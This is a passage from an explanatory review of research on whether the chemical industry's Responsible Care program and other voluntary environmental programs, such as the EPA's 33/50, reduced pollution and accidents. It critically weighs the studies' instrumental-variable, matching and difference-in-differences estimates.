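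King and Lenox suggest that the program itself may instead have led non-members to pollute less, perhaps by drawing the attention of activists and neighbours to companies that hadn't signed. Responsible Care would then have reduced pollution, but mainly at companies that didn't belong to it. The data can't separate this effect from that of the register.

The firm-level regressions count each firm equally, so a small company that cuts its emissions from 10 pounds to 5 affects the results as much as a large one that cuts them from 10 million to 5 million. The results therefore describe the typical firm in each group. Because most non-members were small, they could differ from the change in each group's total emissions.

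### Could members only look slower?

Fuller reporting by members barely distorts a comparison of percentage cuts if the share of emissions each firm reported stayed constant. A firm that always reports 60% of its emissions shows the same percentage fall as it would if it reported everything.

A change in how fully members report their emissions is a bigger problem. Suppose a member's true emissions fall from 100 to 80, while better record-keeping under Responsible Care raises the share it reports from 80% to 95%. Its reported emissions fall from 80 to 76, so a true cut of 20% looks like 5%. Fixed effects don't remove this error, because it changes over time. There is no evidence that reporting changed in this way, but a program that encourages openness could plausibly have that effect.

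Members might also have made their cheap cuts already, but that explanation works only if they were cleaner than they looked. They looked dirtier than average in 1990, and a firm that really is dirtier should have more cheap cuts available. King and Lenox accept that members may have looked dirtier because they reported more of their emissions or produced more per worker. When researchers predict a plant's emissions from its workforce, a plant with few workers for its output looks dirty.

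The workforce figures are also uncertain. King and Lenox had employee numbers for 1996 and estimated earlier years partly from each plant's reports of how its production had changed since the previous year. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger doubt those reports. They cite an oil-industry survey in which companies had no settled method for calculating the change, and warn that a plant whose output fell by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Random errors of this kind make a real difference harder to detect, so they could help explain why King and Lenox's fixed-effects estimates of relative improvement were inconclusive.

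### Estimating the effect of joining

The regressions on relative improvement either compare different firms or depend on the few that changed membership status. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to avoid both problems. They studied 3,278 plants from 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by 4% a year, so the estimated increase equals almost four years of progress. The estimated increase in pollution relative to plant size was similar, at 15.1%.

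Gamper-Rabindran and Finger use instrumental variables. An instrument is something that makes a firm more likely to join Responsible Care but has no other connection with pollution at the plant being studied. Their example is Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs the company less because it has already done some of the work. All of Dow's plants then become more likely to be in the program, including one in Louisiana that faced no such pressure.

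To see how this yields an estimate, suppose companies under pressure in New Jersey are 30 percentage points more likely to join Responsible Care, and their Louisiana plants emit 3% more than other companies' plants there. If the pressure affects Louisiana emissions only through membership, then membership raises emissions by 10% (3% divided by 0.3). But if half of the 3% arose because some of these companies moved their dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, membership raises emissions by only 5%.

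The method therefore works only if there is no other link. For companies with several plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the characteristics of the other plants. In the draft, these included the share of their pollution covered by federal rules on hazardous air pollutants, how polluting their sectors were, and the wealth and education of their neighbours. For the full sample, they used whether a firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed and how popular the program was in the plant's part of the industry. In the draft, they also used whether the firm had been in the program the previous year.

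### How good are the instruments?

Information about other plants is valid only if what happens at one plant doesn't affect another, which is a strong assumption. An engineer who solves a problem in New Jersey will probably tell her colleagues in Louisiana, and a company that has just bought expensive equipment for one plant may have less to spend on the next. In the Dow example, shared know-how would make membership look better than it is, while a smaller budget or relocated production would make it look worse.

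The evidence that local pressure leads firms to join is also weak. In one version of the draft's analysis, firms with more plants in counties that failed to meet federal air-quality standards were less likely to be members, the opposite of what the Dow story implies. The results for neighbourhood wealth and education were inconsistent.

Earlier membership in the trade association predicts participation much better. In the draft, it raised an otherwise average plant's probability of being in the program from 7% to 40%. It also came before Responsible Care, so the program can't have caused it. But firms also chose whether to join the association. If those that joined in the 1980s had older processes or kept more thorough records, their plants could report more pollution in the 1990s for reasons unrelated to the program. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger adjusted for size, sector and past pollution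 in the draft, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Using last year's participation as an instrument has the same problem, because whatever led a firm to join last year probably still applies.

The instruments passed the usual statistical tests. They predicted membership strongly enough to be useful, and the estimates from different instruments differed by no more than chance would allow. If all the instruments share a flaw, however, those estimates can be similar and still wrong. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge in the draft that no test can prove an instrument valid.

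### The earlier draft found no average effect

The draft covered the same years and used the same general method on a smaller sample of 2,735 plants, but reached a milder conclusion. In an ordinary regression, members' plants emitted roughly 24% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than otherwise similar plants. With instrumental variables, the difference fell to about 5% and was not statistically different from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% lower to 12% higher.

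Most of the gap between members' and non-members' emissions in the ordinary regression seems to come from the kind of firm that joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger think that companies whose pollution was hard to cut were drawn to the program because it let them look green. If so, the ordinary regression wrongly attributed members' existing problems to Responsible Care.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger did find that members' pollution per employee was higher in some periods, by about 9% in 1990-1992 and again in 1999-2001, and by about 7% in 1990-1995 taken as a single period. These results were significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as strong about one time in ten. When a study tests several periods, an occasional result like this can be expected by chance.

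The draft's estimates hold the previous year's pollution constant, so they describe what one year of membership adds to a plant's pollution rather than its cumulative effect. About 90% of any increase carries over into the next year. If membership adds 5% in the first year, the gap in the second is about 9.5%, made up of 4.5% carried over and another 5%. A yearly reduction would build up in the same way. The 2% decrease at the favourable end of the interval is therefore a limit on one year's benefit, and several years of membership could have reduced pollution by more.

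This makes it hard to compare the two versions exactly. Even so, their findings differ greatly, although they study the same industry and years with the same general method. One found no detectable average effect, and the other found 15.9% more pollution. The published paper deserves more weight because it includes 543 more plants and went through peer review. But the change suggests that the size of the estimated effect depends on the sample and the details of the model. Neither version found that membership detectably reduced pollution.

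Both also lack figures for how much plants produced. Pollution per employee can rise when a company replaces workers with machines, even if pollution per ton of product does not. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger checked this in the draft by using total pollution instead, and again found no evidence of a reduction. Total pollution is also an imperfect measure, because it rises when a plant makes more.

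Averages might have hidden a group of members that did reduce their emissions, as Dawson and Segerson's model of partial participation would suggest. The draft offers only slight support for this: membership looked less harmful at plants that had been dirtier the year before, perhaps because they had the most to learn from other members. Plant size, firm size and years in the program made no clear difference. The model estimated a statistically significant increase in emissions for 2,459 of the yearly records of members' plants and a significant decrease for 77.

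### Why members' raw figures look better

A footnote in the draft reports that members' pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, while non-members' fell by only 2.6%. Taken alone, these figures suggest that Responsible Care was a great success, which seems to contradict the findings above.

The raw figures compare very different plants. Members' plants had an average of 264 employees, against 102 at other plants. They also emitted about three times as much toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee and were concentrated in dirtier sectors. They might have cut emissions sharply even without Responsible Care, because new federal rules on hazardous air pollutants were forcing the biggest emitters to install better equipment.

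An invented example shows how the adjusted result can be the opposite of the unadjusted one. Suppose heavy emitters are improving quickly because of the new rules, and light emitters are improving slowly. Within each group, members' plants improve by one percentage point less per year than non-members' plants. But members own mostly heavy emitters and non-members own mostly light ones, so members' plants can still improve faster on average.

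| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall at heavy emitters | 11% | 12% |
| Yearly fall at light emitters | 1% | 2% |
| Share of group's plants that are heavy emitters | 90% | 10% |
| Average yearly fall | 10% | 3% |

Members' average result is more than three times as good as non-members', but members do worse than non-members within each of the two plant types. A regression that adjusts for plant type would show the one-point shortfall.

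A few very large emitters can also dominate a group's average. If three of them belong to the program and install scrubbers, the members' average falls sharply even if hundreds of other member plants do nothing. The improvement is real for people living downwind of those three plants, and the raw figures record it, but the figures can't show that Responsible Care caused it.

The adjusted figures are only as reliable as the researchers' measures of what makes plants comparable, and factories in the same broad sector can be quite different. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger don't break down the gap between the raw and adjusted figures, so it is unknown how much of it comes from regulation, a few large plants or other differences.

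### What slower improvement means

Members could improve more slowly than non-members and still cut their emissions substantially. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years King and Lenox studied. Even the 15.9% estimate doesn't imply that members' pollution rose over time. If a plant emitted 100 units in 1988 and would have emitted 60 in 2001 as a non-member, then by this estimate it would have emitted about 70 as a member.

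King and Lenox's results show that members, as a group, did no better than comparable firms outside the program, but they don't establish that joining caused members' slower improvement. The results cast doubt on the hope that peer pressure and shared advice would produce faster progress without penalties, and they are what one would expect if many members shirked. The most direct evidence for moral hazard is the published study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, though its strength depends on how sound its instrumental variables are.

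If Responsible Care also helped non-members, these comparisons would understate its effectiveness. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reply that members should have gained more from new techniques than other firms because they share best practices with one another. This is reasonable for shared know-how but less convincing for public pressure, which could easily have been greater on non-members.

Emissions test only one of the program's six codes. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that managers may have put accident prevention first, since Bhopal prompted the program. Their study of accidents, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), is much more favourable to the program. Their pollution data also end in 2001, before the association required outside certification.

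### The trade association's reply

In a 2002 Duke Chronicle article about the research, Lenox stated the finding more strongly than the original paper had. He told the student newspaper it was "a black eye for the chemical industry" and said that many members were doing next to nothing, which cancelled out the efforts of companies like DuPont. The paper's regressions show that members improved more slowly than non-members on average, but they can't show how many members were doing next to nothing.

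Terry Yosie, the association's vice president for Responsible Care, said the association was taking the research seriously. He pointed to that year's changes, which included a new management system and a security program with outside verification, and to recognition of Responsible Care at the United Nations summit in Johannesburg. As quoted, he did not dispute the figures, but replied that the program had changed since the period they covered. It had, but those changes don't alter the earlier program's record.

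According to Lenox, the association has also argued that industries can cut pollution more cheaply by regulating themselves than by following government rules. None of these studies tests that claim, because they measure emissions and not what companies spent to reduce them. And if members cut emissions no more than non-members did, it is hard to tell which cuts, if any, came from the program.

The American Chemistry Council now publishes its members' emissions. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2% since 2017, while the number of facilities reporting them had risen by 14%. Emissions per facility therefore fell by about 10%, although some of that fall could be because the additional facilities were small. The council's *Protecting the Environment* then reported that members' emissions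 of these pollutants fell by 6% between 2017 and 2023. These totals cover only members, so they can't show whether Responsible Care contributed to the decrease.

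## Accidents among members, and the effect of outside certification

Responsible Care did not detectably reduce members' emissions, but it may have made their plants safer to work in. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's 2013 study estimated that membership reduced serious accidents at members' plants by 69.3%. A second method in the study gave a much smaller reduction, and researchers who later reran the main model on newer data got inconsistent results. In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory, and studies of that change found no clear effect on accidents or emissions.

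### Members' accident record

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, requires employers to report any work accident that kills an employee or puts at least three in hospital. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a slide presentation of a study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, matches these reports with pollution records and membership lists for 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. The plants had 304 reportable accidents, 110 of them fatal.

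They also counted 212 accidents related to the program's codes. These were process failures (such as leaks, fires and explosions) and accidents after which inspectors cited a safety rule that the codes also covered. The table gives the yearly number of accidents per 100 plants.

| | Members' plants | Other plants |
|---|---|---|
| All reportable accidents | 1.59 | 1.12 |
| Code-related accidents | 1.19 | 0.74 |
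| Fatal accidents | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Members did worse on every measure, but their plants were also much bigger. In the same researchers' pollution data, members' plants had about 2.6 times as many employees as other plants. If accidents rose in proportion to the workforce, members would have had about 2.9 accidents per 100 plants, rather than the 1.59 they had. The raw rates are therefore no evidence against Responsible Care. The comparison adjusted for size doesn't show that the program worked either, because large plants may be safer per worker for unrelated reasons.

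The OSHA records cover only harm to employees. They would not include a gas leak that hospitalised neighbours but hurt no workers, even though Bhopal became notorious mainly for harming people outside the plant.

### Two estimates of what membership prevented

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used an instrumental variable to deal with unmeasured differences between members and other firms, as they did in their pollution study. Their instrument was the share of a firm's toxic emissions that federal law classes as hazardous air pollutants. Firms had to install strict controls on these pollutants whether or not they joined the program. A firm that emitted mostly these pollutants could therefore follow the program's pollution code, and get the publicity of membership, at little extra cost. Firms with a higher share were indeed more likely to be members.

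The method requires that this share affect accidents only through membership. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that it does, because equipment that burns or absorbs fumes leaving a plant won't stop a worker from falling or a reactor from overheating. Emissions and workplace safety also fall under different agencies. Some of the pollutants cause cancer, but only after many years, so those illnesses would not show up as accidents.

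A change in safety law during the study may have distorted the results. In 1992 OSHA introduced its Process Safety Management standard, which aimed to prevent chemical accidents. If firms with more hazardous air pollutants also had more processes covered by the new standard, the standard could have reduced their accidents, and the estimated effect of Responsible Care would have wrongly included that reduction.

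The model produced these estimates for members' plants, again per 100 plants a year.

| | Without membership | With membership | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Code-related accidents | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

The reductions in all accidents and in code-related accidents were statistically significant only at the 10% level. The reduction in fatal accidents was not significant, but there were so few deaths that the study could easily have missed a real effect.

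Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also used matching, which pairs each member's plant with a similar plant outside the program. Comparing plants on size, sector, inspection history and a dozen other characteristics at once is difficult, so researchers usually combine them into one number, the estimated probability that a plant with those characteristics belongs to a member, and compare plants with similar probabilities. By this method, membership prevented only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Members' actual rate was 1.59, which implies a rate of 2.25 without the program and a reduction of about 29%.

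### Why the estimates differ so much

Matching assumes that paired plants are alike in everything that affects accidents, including things the researchers couldn't measure. Suppose a member's plant and its match make the same products and have the same number of workers, but the member's plant runs its reactors at much higher pressure. The member's plant would have 4 accidents per 100 plant-years without the program and has 1.6 with it, so the true benefit is 2.4. The matched plant has 2.2, so comparing the two plants gives a benefit of only 0.6.

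An instrumental variable can correct for hidden danger of this kind if the instrument is sound. There were signs of such danger in the results, since firms that were more likely to join for unmeasured reasons also had more accidents for unmeasured reasons. That correlation was 0.29 and, like the main result, significant only at the 10% level.

However, there are good reasons to doubt the larger estimate. Code-related accidents are a subset of all accidents, so plants can't have 6.70 of them and only 4.31 accidents in total. The two figures come from separate runs of the model, and the method doesn't require them to be consistent, but the contradiction shows that the model's estimates for members without the program are unreliable. The estimate for all accidents also implies that Responsible Care prevented about 237 serious accidents at members' plants, although members and non-members together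 had only 304 over the whole period.

A later attempt to repeat the analysis raises a further doubt. In *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, an unpublished appendix to their paper on certification, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) ran a similar model on data from 1995 to 2010. Membership was associated with more accidents in 1995-2004, but the result was not significant. It was associated with fewer accidents in 2005-2010, significant at the 10% level, and had no significant effect over the whole period.

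The instrument, a firm's share of hazardous air pollutants, also predicted membership differently across the datasets. In the original study, firms with a larger share were more likely to join. In the 1995-2004 data they were less likely to join, and in the 2005-2010 data the share barely predicted membership. When an instrument predicts membership this weakly, the result depends mostly on the mathematical form the researchers chose for the model.

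The reversal matters because the original argument for the instrument predicts a positive relationship. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, expected a negative one, reasoning that a firm that has just paid for compulsory equipment will be reluctant to pay for a voluntary program too. Both arguments are plausible, and the data have supported each once. The rerun covered later years and adjusted for somewhat different characteristics, so it doesn't refute the original finding.

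Li and colleagues suggest that Responsible Care may have worked mainly in its early years, or that other firms later caught up by copying members. Either would explain why the benefit disappeared from newer data, but so would an unreliable instrument.

The matching estimate seems the better guide to the likely size of any benefit, since it implies a believable accident rate and doesn't depend on the disputed instrument. But it could be too low if members' plants were more dangerous than they looked, or too high if safety-minded companies were more likely to join. Even the smaller figure would be worthwhile. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran valued the damage avoided across 1,037 member plants at $180 million a year, based on the matching estimate, to $800 million. However, they assumed $26 million of property damage per accident, which is surely too high for accidents such as a worker's fall from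 a ladder.

### Why accidents might fall when emissions did not

Accidents can destroy a company's equipment, halt its production, and lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. A company therefore has a financial reason to prevent them, but it may gain nothing by cutting legal emissions of an unregulated chemical. Accidents also harm other firms in the industry. Barnett and King found that chemical accidents did more of this harm after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up its program.

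But accidents are costly for non-members too, so every chemical company tries to prevent them. For members to do better than others, Responsible Care would have to give them a further reason or means to prevent accidents.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the program added attention from senior managers. Chief executives signed the yearly self-assessments and attended quarterly regional meetings, where the heads of leading firms pressed those who were behind. Plants also had to audit their own safety, which could reveal repairs cheap enough to be worth making without the threat of punishment. This explanation is conjecture, because the study didn't measure managers' attention.

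They also argue that safety is cheaper to improve than pollution, since a company can make a plant safer by reorganising its work but usually needs new equipment to cut emissions. That may often be true, but one of their own examples is BP's Texas City refinery, where investigators blamed the 2005 explosion on cost-cutting and a failure to invest. None of these studies compares what members spent on safety with what they spent on pollution.

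Another possible explanation is that the process safety code gave managers more precise instructions than the pollution prevention code, which let each firm choose how much to cut. The especially large estimate for code-related accidents is only weak evidence for this, because it also implies more code-related accidents than accidents of all kinds. This explanation is also a guess until someone compares the codes, practice by practice, with what plants did.

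Who gets hurt may also matter. The accidents in OSHA's records hurt workers, who therefore have their own reasons to follow a new safety procedure and to complain when a supervisor ignores it. Emissions mostly harm people outside the plant, who can't see whether anyone maintains the equipment, although the Toxics Release Inventory did give them some information about emissions.

Finally, the contrast may be partly an artefact of the methods. The evidence for this is stronger than for the explanations based on attention, cost or the wording of the codes, because the accident model produced an impossible combination of figures and its instrument changed sign in later data. The pollution study also relied on questionable instruments. If membership reduced accidents by about 29% and left emissions unchanged, the contrast is much smaller than in the headline figures.

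### Certification as a before-and-after test

When Responsible Care relied on self-assessment, outsiders struggled to find out whether members followed its rules. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy organisation, telephoned 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about policies the program required them to make public. 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered all nine. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information, according to Li and colleagues.

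Third-party certification became compulsory for every member at once in 2005, so a comparison around this date doesn't depend on why firms had joined years earlier. Researchers can use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession or a new law, and of lasting differences between them, such as the larger size of members' plants.

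Accident counts in the 2014 draft show how this works. They cover 445 plants belonging to members and 1,015 belonging to other firms.

| Accidents per year | 1995-2004 | 2005-2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' plants | 3.2 | 3.8 | +0.6 |
| Other plants | 5.9 | 6.0 | +0.1 |

Accidents rose by about half an accident a year more among members than among other firms. The full analysis also adjusts for past inspections and fines and for plants that entered the data late. The result is similar, at 0.09 more accidents per 100 plants a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

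The estimate is too imprecise to show that certification did nothing. The 95% interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from 0.44 fewer accidents per 100 plants to 0.62 more. Members' plants had about 0.86 accidents per 100 in the certification years, so at the favourable end of the interval, audits would have prevented a third of the accidents members would otherwise have had. Members' plants had only 55 accidents in sixteen years, too few for the study to detect even a benefit of that size.

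Results for single years are even less reliable. The draft reports significantly fewer accidents among members in 2009, when their plants had none. But their plants also had none in 2004, the year before certification became compulsory, so a year without accidents is weak evidence that audits work.

In the published version, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) used a smaller sample of 1,136 plants owned by 566 firms, covering 1996 to 2010. They again found no significant average effect, even after accounting for firms' choice to join. In their 2017 appendix, they also examined injuries and hospitalizations, since audits might make accidents less severe without making them rarer. Their main estimates showed slightly fewer of both, but differences of that size could easily arise by chance.

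Difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel if certification had never happened. It also needs a clear starting date, which certification did not have. The association announced the requirement in 2002, so some members probably improved their plants before 2005 to prepare for the audits. Others didn't complete their first audits until 2007, yet the study counts them as certified from 2005. Auditors also visited only a sample of each company's plants, so many of the plants in the data may never have been visited. These problems with timing and coverage would make a real benefit harder to detect.

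Li and colleagues also lacked membership records for 2002 to 2004. They write in the 2014 draft that the association refused to provide the records despite repeated calls and emails. They assumed that firms on both the 2001 and 2005 lists had stayed throughout, and they dropped from the later data firms that had left in between. The study therefore measures the effect of certification on members that stayed. If careless companies resigned to avoid the auditors, certification could have improved the membership as a whole without making any plant safer.

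### Emissions after certification

Emissions are easier to study than accidents because every plant in the register reports them every year. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no detectable average effect of certification on members' emissions. This result held across a variety of models.

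Earlier drafts by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado reached different conclusions. The May 2013 draft reported that certification had reduced members' emissions. In the December 2013 draft, which covered 935 plants, the reduction appeared in some models and not in others.

In the December draft, the apparent effect of certification depends on whether changes in emissions are measured in pounds or percentages. Before certification, the average member's plant emitted 96,000 pounds a year more than the average non-member's plant. Afterwards the gap was 38,000 pounds, but a few very large plants may account for most of that narrowing. When Vidovic and colleagues compared proportional changes, emissions fell by about 46% at the typical member's plant and by about 50% at the typical non-member's.

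After adjusting for other differences, the estimate in pounds still showed a reduction, but it was significant only at the 10% level. The proportional estimate was close to zero. Certification may have had a later benefit, since members' emissions in 2010 were about 12% lower, relative to non-members', than before certification, and by then every member should have been through at least one round of audits. The recession could also have caused this if demand fell further for members' products than for other firms'.

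The change between drafts also affects how to read the accident study. In 2014, Li and colleagues proposed that certification helps where a program is failing, as with pollution, and adds little where the program already works, as with safety. They based the first half on the early finding that certification had reduced emissions. The published study finds no such effect, so the contrast between pollution and safety no longer holds.

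### Why outside audits may change little

An auditor checks that a company has a management system, meaning that it sets its own goals, assigns people to them, measures progress and corrects mistakes. A plant that plans to cut its leaks by 1% a year and keeps excellent records might pass more easily than one that cuts them by 20% with untidy paperwork. This can't be the whole explanation, because Vidovic and colleagues cite two studies in which plants certified to ISO 14001, which also covers management systems, reduced their emissions more than uncertified plants did.

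Auditors may also be lenient because the members they certify choose and pay them, and an auditor known for failing clients may lose business. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors reported pollution more truthfully when the plants they inspected no longer chose or paid them. Nobody has shown that Responsible Care auditors were lenient for this reason.

An auditor can only report what he finds, so even strict audits don't deter shirking unless failing one has consequences. A company that fails might simply promise to fix the problem, and it faces little penalty if customers and regulators never hear about it.

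Members may also have had less left to do. By 2002 the law already required most of what the program did, so government inspectors could enforce those requirements at both members' and non-members' plants. Li and colleagues add that safety measures are largely in a company's own interest, and that members may have adopted the worthwhile ones before any auditor arrived. They did not test this, and if it were true of all chemical companies, it would be hard to explain how joining Responsible Care could have prevented so many accidents.

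Certification has continued since these studies ended. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 outside audits at members' facilities since 2004. It also reports that since 2017 the most serious class of process safety events has fallen by 24%, and employees' recordable injuries and illnesses have fallen by 26%. Like the council's emissions totals, these figures have no comparison group.

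## Results from other voluntary environmental programs

Responsible Care's poor record on emissions is fairly typical. In most of the other voluntary environmental programs that researchers have studied in the United States, members did no better than comparable nonmembers, or did better only briefly. A few programs have more encouraging results. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016) reviewed this research in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* and noted that it covers relatively few programs. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alone was running almost 40 in 2013. For many state and local programs, researchers have no figures for nonmember firms.

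### The 33/50 program

The most studied program is 33/50, which the EPA launched in 1991. It aimed to cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The agency wrote to chief executives, starting with the 600 companies that released the most. About 1,300 companies joined, accounting for more than 60% of the 1988 emissions.

Joining committed a company to very little. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) explain in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* that members didn't have to set a numerical target and faced no penalty for dropping out. The EPA printed their names in its reports and sent them certificates of appreciation. Members monitored their own compliance with the pledge. But the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions to the Toxics Release Inventory, so researchers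 could compare the two groups.

By the EPA's count, emissions reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early. But Bi and Khanna (2008) point out in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* that companies also had other reasons to cut these chemicals. Two of the 17 damage the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, required companies to phase them out by 1996. Those two made up about 14% of releases in 1988 and fell by 86%, while the other 15 fell by 40%. On these figures, roughly a quarter of the total cut came from chemicals that companies had to give up anyway. All 17 also faced stricter federal air-pollution rules, and the first inventory figures had just brought bad publicity to heavy polluters.

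The 1988 baseline also let companies take credit for cuts they had made before the program existed. In Bi and Khanna's data, releases fell 57.6% by 1995, but about half of that reduction (29.5%) had happened by 1991. The EPA put a larger share of the reduction, 72%, after 1991.

### Why studies of 33/50 disagree

The national total therefore can't show whether the program worked, and researchers have compared participants with other firms instead. They have reached opposite conclusions. (Two economists named Khanna are on opposite sides of the debate. Madhu Khanna worked with Damon and Bi, and Neha Khanna with Vidovic.)

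According to Bi and Khanna's review of the literature, Khanna and Damon's *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999) found that participants in the chemical industry had lower releases in 1989-1993 than they would have had outside the program. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) studied a wider range of industries in 1991-1995 and found that the effect disappeared once they accounted for cuts that companies had made before the program and for changes that affected every firm in a given year.

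Innes and Sam (2008) also covered many industries and allowed for changes over time, but found that participants cut their emissions more, so those adjustments don't settle the matter. The difference persisted in 1996-1998, after the program had ended. Innes and Sam link participation partly to a hope of less attention from regulators.

Studies also disagree because they count participants differently. The EPA recognised a company as a member even if only one of its plants took part. Bi and Khanna obtained records for individual plants and found that 1,268 member companies owned more than 5,800 plants, of which only 1,033 had signed up. Gamper-Rabindran (2006), who found no benefit in most industries, lacked these records and had to count every plant of a member company as a participant.

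Bi and Khanna followed 12,463 plants and estimated that the yearly rate of emissions reduction was 35% higher at plants that had signed up. When they counted all the plants of member companies instead, the figure fell to about 6%. Dilution alone would produce a similar drop. If one plant in six cut its emissions at a 35% higher rate and the other five cut theirs at the usual rate, the average rate would be about 6% higher.

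Plant records make the measurement more accurate, but they may make selection bias worse. A company that had already planned to replace the solvents at one of its plants could enroll only that plant. Bi and Khanna acknowledge that companies may have chosen plants for reasons researchers can't observe, and use instrumental variables to correct for this. Their instruments include past emissions and whether the EPA had invited the company in its first two rounds of letters. Since the first letters went to the heaviest polluters, the timing of an invitation might be related to later emissions for reasons other than participation.

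The 35% estimate also looks too large. The model measures changes in logarithms, so if a yearly gap of 0.35 accumulated for five years, a participant would end up emitting about a sixth as much as an identical plant outside the program. The gap is smaller in the draft's own example, where a plant that emitted 109,000 pounds in 1990 emits 19,000 in 1995 as a participant and 39,000 otherwise. In a similar set of plants that Vidovic and Khanna assembled, total emissions fell by 50.9% at participating plants and 38.6% at the rest, which leaves participants' emissions only about a fifth lower than if they had fallen at the others' rate. These totals aren't strictly comparable with the estimate, because large plants dominate them. Still, the estimate could be right only if, without the program, participants would have done much worse than other plants.

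Vidovic and Khanna used records from 2,034 plants belonging to 197 member companies to compare the 126 plants that had signed up individually with the rest. They reasoned that a single plant gained nothing by signing because the publicity went to the whole company. The comparison therefore tests whether a pledge changes behaviour when it brings no reward. But it would miss any benefit that reached all of a company's plants, for instance if headquarters ordered every manager to cut the 17 chemicals.

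The study concludes that signing up was not associated with lower emissions in any of its analyses, but its results are less clear than that. All three main models give a negative estimate, and one of the estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level. In the first model, participation is associated with 43% lower emissions, but the 95% interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from 75% lower to 29% higher. The results are too imprecise to establish that the pledge had no effect.

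Vidovic and Khanna also tried a larger sample of 8,583 plants, including those of companies that never joined, and found no significant effect. When they applied Bi and Khanna's method to their own data, participating plants appeared to emit more than others, although the result was significant only at the 10% level. The same method had given a large reduction in the other sample, so neither figure seems reliable.

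Results also depend on which companies a study includes. Studies that adjust for a company's finances usually need stock-market data, which leaves out privately owned firms. The table shows how far emissions of the 17 chemicals fell between 1991 and 1995 in the full EPA records and in the smaller sample of listed companies.

| | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in the EPA's records | 41.8% | 30.4% |
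| Listed companies only | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All plants of member companies | 52.3% | 39.5% |
| Plants of listed member companies only | 46.3% | 42.8% |

Participants did clearly better than non-participants in the full records, but most or all of the gap disappears among listed companies. A researcher who studies only listed companies is therefore likely to find a smaller effect even before running any regression. Vidovic and Khanna added the larger sample because they recognise that their main one may be unrepresentative.

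Some participants may have cut pollution more than they otherwise would have, even if the average effect was small. Bi and Khanna found the largest reductions at plants that joined in 1991, while plants that joined later did not do significantly better than non-participants. The later members might have been free-riding on the reputation that early members had earned for the program. But the early members included many of the heaviest polluters, which had more to cut and more reason to fear bad publicity.

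### Climate, skiing and waste programs

Most programs lack emissions data from a compulsory register. The US Department of Energy ran a register in which companies could report their own cuts in greenhouse gases. Kim and Lyon (2011) compared participating companies with similar companies that didn't take part. According to Griffiths and colleagues' summary of the study, participants' emissions rose while non-participants' emissions fell. Vidovic and Khanna cite the study as evidence that companies chose strategically what to disclose. For instance, an electric utility could report the savings from a new wind farm and leave out a coal plant that it was running for longer.

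Climate Challenge, another Department of Energy program whose members were utilities, aimed to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider (2000) evaluated it, and Griffiths and colleagues say the result matched King and Lenox's finding on Responsible Care. Members improved no more than other utilities and may have done worse.

The ski industry's program, Sustainable Slopes, relied on resorts to monitor themselves. Rivera, de Leon and Koerber (2006) compared participating resorts with others over the program's first five years and found no difference in environmental performance.

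Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2007) matched members of the EPA's Climate Wise program with similar non-members and found that members improved at first, but the gains vanished after one or two years. This could happen if members made a few cheap improvements and then stopped, or if non-members made the same improvements slightly later, in which case the program would have sped up cuts that were coming anyway.

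Strategic Goals, a program for metal finishers, showed the opposite pattern. It had no visible effect at first, but Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009) found that members made greater progress than non-members in later years. The threat of regulation helped explain the cuts in both groups. An evaluation that stopped after two years would have overstated the effect of Climate Wise and understated that of Strategic Goals.

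The EPA's Green Lights program encouraged companies to install efficient lighting. According to Griffiths and colleagues, two evaluations found that the program improved energy efficiency, although members would have made some of the upgrades without it. Efficient lighting lowers a company's electricity bill, so a promise to install it was easier to keep than a promise to cut an unregulated chemical.

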